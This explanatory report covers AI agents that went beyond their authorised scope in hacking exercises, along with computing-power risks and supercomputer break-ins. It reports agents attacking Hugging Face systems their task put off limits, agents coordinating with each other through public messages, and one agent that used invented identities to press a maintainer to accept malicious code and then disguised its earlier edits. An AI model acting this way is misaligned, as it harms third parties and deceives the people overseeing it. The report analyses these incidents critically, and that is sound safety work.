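The agents also didn't seem to be trying to do damage. One found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but didn't, calling the ethical risk huge, though it kept exploring the company's systems. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But this restraint was very limited. The investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

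### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that had published Summerfield and colleagues' sceptical paper a year earlier, soon had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents acted on the real internet against real people or organisations, 19 times in all.

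Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which came from 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. These rates are rough because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

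That agent was trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which anyone can use and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it admits that several attempts came close to succeeding.

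The institute's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their sandbox. The institute had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI attributes this behavior to the agents trying to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. But some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. The institute hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it writes that such instructions had not clearly been necessary with models trained to behave well.

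The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name recalls the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. It fits an agent that attacks a stranger's software to finish an exercise, and it doesn't imply that the agent had a hidden plan.

According to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people. Hacking exercises are full of invented companies and employees. If the agent took the people it deceived for part of the exercise, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people in ordinary use, though the harm to the maintainer would have been the same.

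Most of what is known about this case comes from the institute, which had an awkward mistake to explain. It declined interview requests from Scientific American but has published a fuller technical account. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed to the institute that some of the agents' actions broke GitHub's rules. The institute also planned to have METR review the incident.

### Did the agents do what they were directed to do?

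Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, thinks people have made too much of the Hugging Face attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues against a bill that the attack prompted and describes "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". He said this in late July, about a month before the investigators published their findings.

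He has a point about the circumstances. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, removed the filters that would have discouraged them, and unknowingly given many of them tasks they could not complete. On 27 June, its staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. Stories about rogue machines can distract from these choices, which people made.

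But OpenAI told its agents to break into one particular piece of software through one particular flaw, not to attack Hugging Face. Many agents acknowledged in their working notes that other companies' systems were off limits. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." Staff who let a test continue are tolerating its side effects, not ordering them.

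OpenAI doesn't accept Thierer's description either. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security. This admission is fairly credible because a company has little to gain from saying that its models exceeded their limits.

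Thierer's objection is stronger for the UK runs, where the agents had open internet access and no instruction against deceiving people. But the institute had asked them to solve a challenge in a simulated network, and nobody had asked them to attack a public project. If the developers' account of ROME is right, the objection fails there because none of ROME's tasks involved mining.

At the other extreme, 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case in which a company "lost control of its AIs so badly" that a person who did the same would have committed a serious felony. Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. The strict definition hardly fits, because OpenAI put initial containment measures in place the day after it noticed something suspicious. The European Union's looser wording fits better, because hundreds of agents spent days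 on an attack that broke their instructions without OpenAI's knowledge.

The agents at OpenAI and the UK institute were mostly trying to succeed in a test, using means their operators had not authorised. There is no good evidence that they were pursuing destruction, money or their own survival. Clearer instructions and tasks that an agent can complete would probably prevent some of this behaviour. They would not be enough by themselves, because OpenAI's agents had already been told which flaw to use, and some of the UK agents had a solvable challenge.

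## What harm can computing power do, and what else would it take?

Computing power is the main thing an attacker needs to guess an encryption key, and it helps AI agents break into networks. It is much less help to someone who wants a nuclear weapon or a dangerous virus, because the main obstacles are getting the materials and the practical skill.

### Codebreaking

Encryption scrambles data with a key, a string of ones and zeros called bits. Someone without the key can try every possible key, an attack called brute force. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values.

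Suppose a machine could test 10¹⁸ keys a second. This assumption favors the attacker, because El Capitan performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and testing one key takes many operations.

- **56-bit keys**, the length in the US government's encryption standard of 1977, have about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values. The machine would try them all in 0.07 seconds.
- **128-bit keys**, a common length today, have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The machine would need about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

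A million such machines would still need about ten million years for the 128-bit keys. No supercomputer will break modern encryption this way, although an attacker might find a mathematical weakness in the method or a mistake in the software that uses it.

An attacker with a stolen password doesn't have to search for the key, because the system will unscramble the data for anyone who logs in with that password. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with credentials that people had left exposed online. Passwords are also easier to guess than keys. Eight characters chosen at random from the 95 on a keyboard allow about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ combinations, fewer than there are 56-bit keys. A website can lock an account after a few wrong guesses, which makes the attacker's speed useless. But an attacker who has copied the site's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses against it at full speed,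 unless the site used a deliberately slow scrambling method.

### How many agents could one machine run?

A large machine could also do harm by running a great many AI agents at once. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a cluster (a group of linked chips) has 200,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and puts 10% of that speed to use. Suppose also that the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. That is about right for a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. If every agent writes 50 tokens a second, the sum is:

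1. 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second of useful work
2. 2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 10⁸ tokens per second
3. 10⁸ ÷ 50 = 2 million agents

Memory limits would lower that figure. While an agent works, the chips must store a record of what it has read and written, which can take many gigabytes on a long task. Suppose each chip has 100 gigabytes free after loading its share of the weights, and each agent's record takes 20 gigabytes. Each chip then has room for five agents, so the cluster has room for one million.

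The chip also has to reread the whole record to write each new token. At 50 tokens a second, it must read 1,000 gigabytes a second for each agent, and the fastest AI chips can read only several thousand. The processors therefore spend much of their time waiting for data, which is one reason to count only 10% of their speed.

Agents also read far more than they write. In a UK government hacking test in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra processed a median of 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If each token took as much computing as the calculation above assumes, the cluster could run only about 76,000 such agents. The real number would be higher, because software can reuse much of its work on text that the model has already read.

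Epoch AI reached a larger figure, 7 million "digital workers", by comparing the tokens AI models process in a day with the number a human worker processes while reading, thinking and writing. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example. The figure measures human-sized workloads, and only on tasks AI can already do. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) looks at agents that work a 40-hour week without waiting for instructions. It argues that the world's computing power would support far fewer of them than most people expect, though the number is growing quickly.

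All these estimates are rough, but even the lowest is far more than an attacker would need. On the assumptions above, the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face could have run on 70 to 140 chips. A million agents could attack many targets at once. They would be less useful on a single hard problem, since copies of one model are likely to get stuck in the same place.

### Cyberattack

The UK institute, AISI, has measured how far computing power helps agents break into its simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates they would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability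 advancing?* reported in May that a newer version finished in 6 of 10.

No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill to do this. The study found no point at which extra tokens stopped helping, but performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many tokens as the last.

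Attackers can also use computing power to make repeated attempts. If an agent has a 3 in 10 chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Repetition works well in a simulation that ignores failed attempts, but against a real company, a failed attempt could set off an alarm and make the next one harder. AISI acknowledges that its early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert.

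#### A harder network

AISI then built a better-protected range, Zero Energy, with no deliberate route in. It simulates a company that does sensitive research. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no login and must recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research section. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AI solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

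AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding one GPT-6 Astra run lost to an unrelated fault. The median cost per success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

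At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a second of useful work for the cluster described above. The true amount depends on the model's size. A developer needs a supercomputer to train a model this capable, but an attacker clearly doesn't need one to use it. Attacking a network costs as much as a hotel room for anyone who can use the trained model without its safeguards.

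Most people can't use it that way, because the public versions have safeguards that AISI switched off for its test. Models with downloadable weights are a bigger worry, since no company can watch how people use them. AISI found that the gap between these models and the best closed ones on hacking tasks had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that the downloadable models might not match the more recent jumps in ability.

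Zero Energy was easier than a well-run company's network in several ways. Help Net Security lists the main ones:

- Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.
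- A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router fault matters most, because it removed part of the attack that the test was meant to include. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. That may be true of their skill, since a larger budget or a human helper could improve it. But it would be wrong to treat the success rate as a floor for attacks on real companies, where someone might notice the intruder during the 15 hours. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in the centre's post about the test, called the result a significant step up but said it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

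Other evidence points to rapid improvement. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That is a large gain in one generation, though the best model still failed more than half. The Jakarta Post reports that AI has also played a part in recent attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

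All of these tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges that models may recognise a test, which makes such figures less reassuring. A model that oversteps half as often is also not necessarily safer if it can break into far more networks.

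### Nuclear weapons

A program used in place of an underground nuclear test divides a simulated warhead into a huge number of small cells and calculates how heat, pressure and particles move between them in tiny time steps. More computing power allows smaller cells and fewer simplifications.

A supercomputer can't supply the facts that go into the equations, such as how plutonium behaves after decades in storage or under the pressures inside an explosion. Scientists get those facts from laboratory experiments and past tests. They also check the program by seeing whether it reproduces the known result of a test. States have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), and the United States accounts for about half of them. A newcomer with an identical supercomputer would have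 much less to check its program against, so it could get a very precise answer and have no way of knowing that it was wrong.

Fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction, is an even tighter limit. The designers of the Hiroshima bomb had no general-purpose electronic computer and never tested the design at full scale. They needed enriched uranium above all, and the United States built an enormous industrial site in Tennessee to produce it.

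To build a nuclear weapon today, a state would still need reactors or enrichment plants, a supply of uranium, and years of work by specialists. An AI system might save those specialists time by helping them design equipment or solve problems. But someone would have to build and run the plant, and other governments would be looking for it. The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* reports that India told the UN it would help keep nuclear weapons, materials and technology from terrorists.

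Extra computing power is therefore most useful to states that already have the data and the material. Those states could use it to maintain or improve an arsenal, which helps explain why governments limit exports of computing for weapons work.

### Biology

Biological weapons take less industry to make than nuclear ones, so people worry more that good advice could replace expertise. AI models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience do the practical work.

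Researchers gave 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants received no instructions for the experiments and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

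The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers use to deliver genes. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to about 2.6 times that rate.

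On the intermediate task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached each step but one. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

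The trial also provides some evidence about computing power itself, because participants who used more tokens per session were not reliably more likely to succeed at growing cells. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The token result fits AISI's finding, from its work on larger budgets, that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work and help little when feedback is weak or absent. An agent can find out within seconds whether its attack code runs, while a person growing cells may wait days before they die and may not know why they did.

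The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results are partly out of date, and the hacking tests show how much can change between generations. A newer model might remove one of the participants' main obstacles by suggesting the right DNA sequences, although they would still have to handle the samples correctly. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might get more from good advice.

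Developers count biological misuse among the most important risks of their models, but it is difficult to assess. Hong and colleagues note that the few earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, had ten participants or fewer or covered only short tasks. A developer's assessment of a newer model would also be weak if it relied on written questions, because people can fail in the laboratory even with excellent instructions.

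### What a machine needs besides computing power

An AI system that set out to do serious harm would need several things that more chips don't provide.

A supercomputer would need a network connection to its target. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so although the agents could take over the whole simulated company, they could not reach a real one. The supercomputer would also need credentials, or a security flaw that let it in without them. Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker has to gain initial access and then avoid or outpace the network's defenders.

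Money is less of an obstacle to a cyberattack than to almost anything else, as the $168 runs show. Someone still has to open an account and pay for the model's computing time, unless the agent steals it. A laboratory or an enrichment plant costs far more, and money alone may not buy one, because suppliers can ask who a customer is and what the goods are for.

People would also have to make, move and assemble the physical materials. An agent could hire, deceive or persuade them, but each person added would be another chance for the plan to fail. In the UK institute's runs, one maintainer kept an agent's malicious code out of a public project by refusing it. A plan that needed dozens of people to do stranger things for months would be much harder to hide.

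Control of physical equipment is the requirement that software comes closest to meeting by itself, because operators have connected so many industrial machines to networks. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so the attempt didn't test its skill with industrial equipment. AISI reports that by May the newer version had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that an owner can't count on industrial equipment being too specialised for an AI model to operate. It doesn't show that an agent could take over a real plant, because the model started inside the simulated network, which had no defenders.

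The owner can keep a person between the software and the equipment, or leave the equipment off the network. This matters most for the launch of nuclear weapons.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch?

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. India has told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make this decision, according to The Tribune.

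At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, all countries without nuclear weapons, called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their nuclear weapons. They also warned about AI in early warning systems and in command and control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, WGAU reports, and the treaty doesn't bind them.

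The pledges are political promises, and none of them allows outsiders to inspect a command system. They are still worth having, because a state has little to gain from handing the final decision to software, and a public promise gives its officers grounds to object if someone proposes doing so.

A promise about the final decision leaves out much of what leads up to it. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission, where it helps analyse vast amounts of data. Kimball worries that faster analysis will weaken human oversight of "not only key decisions, but the plans that support them".

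An AI system that can't launch anything could still contribute to a launch by producing a false warning that people believe. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. He could see that the system was reporting only a handful of missiles, which made no sense to him given what he knew about how a war would start.

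A president with a few minutes to decide, reading a summary written by software, would have less evidence to judge by but would still count as in control under the pledges. A stronger commitment would also cover early warning and require people to check any alert against a source that the same software hasn't processed.

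## How do computing centres control who runs what, and where has that failed?

Anyone who wants to use a supercomputer for harm must first get a program onto it. Computing centres guard against misuse with a series of checks, from reviewing projects to monitoring outgoing traffic. Most of these checks establish who the user is or how much of the machine they may use, and few examine what a program does. Intruders have therefore often succeeded with stolen logins, and a centre may learn of a break-in only when someone outside it reports the problem.

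### The checks, in the order a user meets them

Scientists usually apply to use a supercomputer. On Fugaku, the flagship machine of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, a separate body called RIST selects the users, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026). Reviewers judge whether the research merits time on the machine, and successful applicants get an allocation of computing time.

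Light review continues afterwards. On another of its machines, HOKUSAI BigWaterfall2, RIKEN requires a usage report from each of its own projects and withdraws access if the report is late (RIKEN, *Acceptance of HBW2 FY2025 Usage Report has started*, 2026). The project's leader or deputy writes the report, so it would catch a careless user more easily than a dishonest one.

The centre also checks that applicants are who they claim to be. RIKEN holds each Fugaku user's name, affiliation, address and telephone number, and a record of the type of document they showed. If someone misuses an account, investigators know whom to question. But someone who later steals an approved account can use it without going through the identity check.

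Many scientists log in with SSH keys so they don't have to type a password every time they connect. Software creates a pair of matching files, a private key that the user keeps and a public key that the user copies to every machine they want to reach. Anyone who has the private key can log in as that user, unless the user has locked it with a passphrase.

James Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Bath, led the university's response to a break-in in 2020. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026), he points out that the software asks for a passphrase to protect the private key but accepts a blank one. He adds that administrators see only the public key, so they can't tell whether the user has protected the private key, or even which computer it is on.

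Multi-factor login requires further proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, which a thief with only a copied key can't supply.

Once inside, a user should be able to reach only part of the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended four security zones in SP 800-223, its 2024 guide to protecting supercomputers:

- **The access zone** contains the login nodes.
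- **The computing zone** contains the nodes that run jobs.
- **The storage zone** contains the files.
- **The management zone** contains the management nodes.

The management zone needs the strictest protection, because an intruder there could create accounts, raise job limits and erase the evidence. In January 2025, NIST followed the guide with a draft of SP 800-234, an "overlay" that adapts the US government's general list of security controls to supercomputers. NIST can't impose either document on centres outside the US, such as those in Edinburgh or Kobe.

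The scheduler then limits the size and length of each job. El Capitan's main queue allows jobs of up to 24 hours, while Bath allowed up to a week. Long jobs are convenient for scientists, but they make a machine harder to protect, because staff normally wait for jobs to finish before they update the software. Davenport writes that clearing Bath's machine of running jobs could take a week or more, and he lists updating only once a year among its weaknesses.

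Centres can move faster in an emergency. On 30 April 2026, the Institute of Science Tokyo closed the login nodes of its TSUBAME4 machine to deal with a security flaw and reopened them at ten the next morning, according to its *Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension* (2026). Osaka University repaired a serious flaw in two machines over the same two days, according to its *Emergency Maintenance of SQUID and OCTOPUS* (2026).

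Hokkaido University disconnected all users from its login nodes on 1 May but let batch jobs continue (*Notice of Emergency Supercomputer Maintenance*, 2026). This protected scientists' work, but it would also have let any job an intruder had already submitted keep running. Later that month, the university withdrew several tools for inspecting programs while it waited for a permanent fix for a vulnerability (*Regarding Temporary Restrictions on Certain Functions Due to Supercomputer Vulnerability Mitigation*, 2026).

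Usage accounting charges each job to a project's allocation. If a thief runs a large program from a stolen account, the owner may notice the missing hours, but only if the system charges for them correctly. Kyushu University's *Notice Regarding Point Deduction Issue in the Node Reservation System* (2026) reports that a software fault had stopped the university's system from charging people for the nodes they reserved. The university waived the charges for past use and began charging correctly on 26 January 2026.

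Of these checks, monitoring comes closest to examining what a program does. Staff can look for unfamiliar software, work at odd hours or connections to unknown addresses. Heavy processor use is a poor clue by itself, because a legitimate simulation also keeps the processors busy for hours. Outgoing traffic is a better clue, because few simulations need to contact an unknown computer, and a firewall first exposed ROME's mining.

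For classified work, owners also keep the machine off the internet, on a separate network like El Capitan's. Physical isolation protects well against remote intruders but does little to stop insiders. Isolating Fugaku would defeat its purpose, which is to let universities and companies across Japan share it.

### Stolen keys across Europe

In May 2020, intruders attacked at least a dozen supercomputers in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and Spain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020). They used logins stolen from university networks in China and Poland. Scientists often have accounts at several centres, so a single theft could give intruders access to several machines.

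Davenport explains how the intruders could move from one centre to the next. SSH keeps a list of the machines a user has connected to, and many users also have a settings file that gives the address, username and key for each one. An intruder who took over an account could read both files, copy any unprotected private key and log in at the next centre.

In at least two of the attacks, the intruders used an ordinary account to gain full administrator control. They installed software to mine the cryptocurrency Monero and set it to run only at night. SiliconANGLE attributes the extra control to a flaw in the Linux operating system. Davenport, writing six years later, reports that the method is still unknown outside classified circles.

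Such an attack can go unnoticed for more than a week, as it did at Bath. Davenport's team later treated 3 May as the start of the attack on the university's machine, Balena. The first warning came at 11.23 pm on 11 May, when Balena's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about trouble at ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The email's bland subject line did not suggest an emergency.

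Staff started work on the problem the next afternoon and cut Balena's outgoing connections at about six that evening. On 13 May they concluded that intruders had compromised the machine, and at 3.27 pm they told users it was offline. That was 40 hours after the email and about ten days after the attack began. Davenport had discovered that morning that spam filters had been catching the team's messages about the incident.

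Nothing in Davenport's account suggests that Bath's own monitoring would have raised the alarm. Edinburgh also relied on a tip, which passed from the Jülich research centre in Germany to the German branch of the supercomputer manufacturer Cray, then to its British branch, and then to ARCHER's staff. Some British centres shared what they knew only within a small group, and universities outside it fared much worse than Bath.

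The main failure was at the login, where a stolen key was enough to pass as a real user. According to ITPro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware*, Edinburgh cancelled every password and key on the ARCHER supercomputer and told users they would in future need both a password and a key with a passphrase. This is better than a key alone, but an intruder who controls a scientist's laptop could copy the key and record the password and passphrase as the scientist types them. A code from a separate device is harder to steal.

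ITPro also lists shutdowns at Jülich, Dresden, Barcelona and the Leibniz centre in Bavaria, and five affected machines at universities in south-west Germany. The Swiss national centre closed its systems to outside access. Balena returned to service on 22 May, although its staff didn't know how the intruders had gained administrator control and so couldn't be sure they had fixed the vulnerability.

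The motive is uncertain too. Davenport and some of his colleagues suspect that the cryptocurrency mining was camouflage. SiliconANGLE notes that most of the targets were doing research on Covid-19, which a foreign government might have wanted to steal. The intruders also left behind a hidden file that was probably a tool for altering logs, so the centres couldn't fully trust their own records.

### The alleged theft from Tianjin

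On 6 February 2026, an account called FlamingChina posted samples of what it claimed were more than 10 petabytes of stolen Chinese research, including documents about missiles and bombs. The seller wanted hundreds of thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency for the full collection. In an April report for CNN, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, Yee traces the material to the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients.

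Someone claiming to be the hacker told the security researcher Marc Hofer that they had entered through a compromised VPN, a service that gives remote users an encrypted connection to a private network. They said they then used a network of automated programs to copy the data over about six months, sending it to many servers so that no single transfer looked suspicious.

CNN couldn't verify this account or the origin of the data. Several experts thought the samples looked genuine, and Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne said they were exactly what he would expect from such a centre. But even genuine samples wouldn't prove that the seller has 10 petabytes or that the theft happened as described, and the seller has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

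If the account is true, the login controls failed first, and then the monitoring of outgoing traffic failed for months. Ten petabytes in six months is an average of about 630 megabytes a second. Splitting the data among many servers would hide it from software that looks for one large transfer, but it would be harder to hide from staff who compared total outgoing traffic with what their clients had asked for. As far as is publicly known, the seller's advertisement revealed the theft.

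### Mining on Lengau

Lengau, a supercomputer at South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, dates from 2016 and has more than 32,000 processor cores. At the end of May 2026, intruders got into parts of the system and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. In August, Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* that the science minister, Blade Nzimande, had given the cause in a written reply to a member of parliament.

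Nzimande blamed "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system". Some of its components were ageing, and their manufacturers no longer fully supported them. Manufacturers may stop issuing security updates for such equipment, so even careful operators may have no fix to install.

The control that failed was therefore software maintenance. Monitoring may have failed too, because Nzimande's remedies include better monitoring for abnormal workloads and suspicious logins. Mzekandaba doesn't explain how the miners were discovered or how long they had been active.

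The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research runs the computing centre and also employs the "independent" specialists who helped to investigate. Nzimande promised independent checks of the repairs as well. Those checks would be more convincing if someone outside the council carried them out and published the results.

### The web page that led into Fugaku

On 16 November 2026, RIKEN announced that intruders had got into Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020, and that it had suspended the machine with no date for a restart (Xinhua, *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer*, 2026). The intruders entered through a public web page that displayed how busy the machine was. From there they reached the internal network that staff use to operate Fugaku, took control of several servers and installed malicious programs.

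RIKEN gave unusually exact times, which 日本時事新聞 collected:

| November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10–13 | Intruders enter through the status page |
| 12 | RIKEN and its maintenance contractor notice suspicious traffic |
| 13, 4.33 pm | RIKEN confirms the break-in |
| 13, 10.07 pm | RIKEN isolates the system that let the intruders in |
| 14, 4.30 am | RIKEN suspends Fugaku's service and cuts off outside access |
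| 14, 8.20 pm | RIKEN replaces the management keys |
| 15, 4.18 pm | RIKEN emails users, stops all jobs and cancels every user's login key |

Monitoring at RIKEN detected the intruders about two days after they first got in, far sooner than at Bath. But the response took another two days, and the most drastic step came last. RIKEN did not finish stopping the jobs that users had already submitted until almost 36 hours after it had closed the machine to the outside world.

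A page that anyone on the internet could open had a route to the management network, which NIST's four zones are meant to prevent. RIKEN has since made separating the two a condition for restarting the machine, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, also questioned whether RIKEN had separated its critical systems properly.

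The intruders accessed the personal details of 4,222 Fugaku users. They may also have taken the names and email addresses of up to 375 users of Rikyu, a new RIKEN machine for AI research, because both machines used the same login system. The education minister told reporters that the intruders had taken a key that gave administrator access to Fugaku's servers.

They also took 430 keys and other credentials that users had stored on Fugaku for logging in to other supercomputers and cloud services. Of these, 233 had no passphrase. The intruders had already tried some of them elsewhere, but RIKEN has not disclosed where or whether they succeeded. Cancelling a stolen key on Fugaku does not stop a thief from using it at another centre, so each user had to cancel their keys wherever they worked.

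Intruders had used the same weakness to break into computing centres across Europe in 2020, and Kyoto University could have taken the sensible precaution of turning on multi-factor login at any time since. It did so on the day news of the Fugaku breach broke, to keep the stolen keys from opening its own supercomputer, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), which relays reporting by Nikkei Asia.

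RIKEN had given security some attention, and in April it had published a notice about the *Update of security-related systems (such as operating systems) of the supercomputer Fugaku* (2026). But it acknowledged that security was a small part of Fugaku's running costs. Those costs come to about 14 billion yen this financial year, including about 13 billion for electricity and other operating expenses. On 5 November, five days before the first intrusion, the Japanese government had warned organisations to check what they were exposing to the internet and said that attackers were probably using AI to find targets. No one has published evidence that attackers used AI this way at Fugaku.

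### Insiders and the criminal law

In February 2018, the Russian authorities detained engineers at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov who had tried to mine cryptocurrency on one of its supercomputers. Unlike the earlier intruders, who were all outsiders, these engineers already had access. According to press reports at the time, the machine was not supposed to be connected to the internet, and the security department was alerted when the engineers tried to connect it.

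Project review, identity checks and the login did not stop the engineers, because they were trusted employees. Physical isolation did help, because mining makes money only if the computer can communicate with the outside world, so the engineers had to break a conspicuous rule. An insider could have falsified a simulation without any outside connection. The press reports did not establish how long the scheme had been running.

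A court in Sarov convicted the engineers in 2019, and the penalties ranged from a fine to a prison sentence. The case fell under the computer crime provisions of Russia's criminal code, including Article 272 on unlawful access to protected computer information.

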